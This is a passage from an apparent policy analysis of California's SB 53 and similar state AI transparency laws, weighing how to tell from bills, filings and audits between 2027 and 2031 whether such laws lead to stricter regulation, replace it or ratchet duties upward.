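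A federal law might also be the outcome an observer is looking for. In February 2026, Senator Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported. If Congress copied the act and barred states from going further, observation of California would end, but the federal ceiling would be evidence for the substitute path. If a court struck down SB 53 on unrelated grounds, observation would end without providing evidence for any path. An observer should therefore record both when and why each observation ended.

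A change of government can end an observation if the new government repeals the law before anyone has had time to learn from it. More often, it only changes the odds that the law will be amended. After Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the Legislature can still amend SB 53, but his successor may be much more or less willing to sign a strict bill. Maltzman and Shipan found that later political conditions affect whether Congress amends a law. It would be better to analyse each governor's term separately than to assume that the chance of amendment stays the same across terms.

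When to start counting is also unclear. The count could begin when Newsom signed SB 53, when its duties took effect, or when the first public account of incidents comes out in January 2027. Only the last date matters for the claim that legislators learn from published incident data. Counting from that date, no years of silence had passed by December 2026.

### Whether fast progress shortens the wait

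AI may not take as long as chemicals did. Ziosi and her co-authors write that in the year after SB 53 passed, risks that had been hypothetical became documented, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential as models improve. Crises have often led to reform. Fung and colleagues recount that the securities rules expanded after the collapse of conglomerates' share prices in the late 1960s, revelations of corporate bribery in the 1970s and the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. If AI produces a crisis every year instead of every decade, legislators will have many more chances to act.

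But legislatures and agencies haven't sped up at the same rate. California's Legislature usually finishes its odd-year session in September, and most new laws take effect the following January. A problem revealed in January 2027 would therefore normally lead to a binding duty in January 2028 at the earliest. Building institutions to set standards can take much longer. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over accounting standards in 1934, but an authoritative body didn't begin setting them until about 40 years later. There is still no agreed standard for testing a frontier model's safety, so a legislature can't easily require developers to meet one.

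Illinois added audits less than five months after SB 53 took effect. That was fast, but the state copied most of its law from California and went no further than verification. Writing a conduct standard from scratch would be harder.

Fast AI progress also leads to amendments that provide little evidence of whether a law is a stepping stone, a substitute or a ratchet, such as a higher computing threshold that only keeps the law applying to the same few companies.

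If progress in AI made everything five times faster, the median waits would be two and eight years instead of 10 and 40. Three years of silence would then give a ratio of about 0.46, which is worth noticing, but reaching 0.1 would still take almost nine years. By then, the models that prompted the law would be long obsolete, so a verdict based on silence alone would come too late for legislators deciding whether to strengthen the law.

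### Dates to watch

The contents of filings and bills can give an answer much sooner. Suppose the chance that at least one Californian AI bill in 2027 relies on the state's first incident account is 40% on the stepping-stone path and 10% on the substitute path. If a bill does rely on it, the likelihood ratio is four in favour of the stepping-stone path. If none does, the ratio is 0.67, as much evidence as almost eight years of silence under the original assumptions.

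The table lists the main opportunities for tests like this, with the result that would favour each path.

| Date | Event | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | California's first accounts of incidents and whistleblower reports, and first advice on definitions | Legislators address a problem the accounts reveal, or narrow a duty that proves useless | The accounts lack useful detail, and officials cite them as proof of oversight | Officials propose wider duties even though credible evidence is reassuring |
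| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Its new office changes its rules in response to filings | Legislators cite the office as a reason not to act, and it writes no rules | The office adds duties before it has evidence to justify them |
| September–October 2027 | California finishes work on its 2027 bills | New duties go beyond Newsom's recommendations because of something in a filing | The governor vetoes a standard because SB 53 is enough | Duties grow without any reference to what the filings showed |
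| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audit duty begins | Audit results lead to stricter or lighter rules | Companies use favourable audits of weak frameworks to defeat a standard | Audits keep expanding despite good results |

The no-effect account has no column because it predicts that states without a transparency law will do much the same things as states with one, at about the same time. Michigan is the best place to check this, and Massachusetts will be just as good if its negotiators drop the proposed AI rules by 5 January.

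California's accounts are the earliest test, but they won't give a result on the day they appear. Sponsors normally have until about the third week of February to introduce bills, so they would have roughly seven weeks to read the accounts and respond. Reliance on the accounts could reasonably first appear in the committee analyses that follow in the spring and early summer. According to National Law Review, a report on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, is due on the same day as the accounts. CalCompute is meant to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, so progress on it wouldn't be evidence for any of the paths.

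The hack makes California's 2027 session harder to interpret. A bill that only enacted Newsom's November recommendations could be entirely a response to the events of July 2026. A new duty that nobody had proposed by November 2026 and that addressed a problem first described in January's accounts would be much stronger evidence. A veto message that cited SB 53 would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

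New York's first year should produce filings, but probably not rules that depend on them. If the office proposed a rule in the spring of 2027, it would have only a few months of its own evidence, though it could also use the frameworks that developers have published in California. A rule proposed in 2028 would be a fairer test of whether rules depend on the filings. If the office proposed no rule in 2027, that would mean very little, since a new regulator has to hire people and design its forms first.

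Illinois will take longer still. Its audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, but a developer that used the whole year and then the 30 days allowed for publication might not release its first summary until January 2029. Congress could also block state audits before then. If it did, the Illinois test would be cut short, and the missing audits wouldn't be evidence against the stepping-stone hypothesis.

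If the audits go ahead, they will provide the first independently checked evidence on whether developers follow their own frameworks. This matters most for the ratchet account, which can be tested fairly only if there is credible evidence that developers are complying. Three rounds of audits would be public by about January 2031. If the results were good and legislators then cited them as the reason for auditing developers with clean records only every two years, that would be strong evidence against the ratchet account in Illinois.
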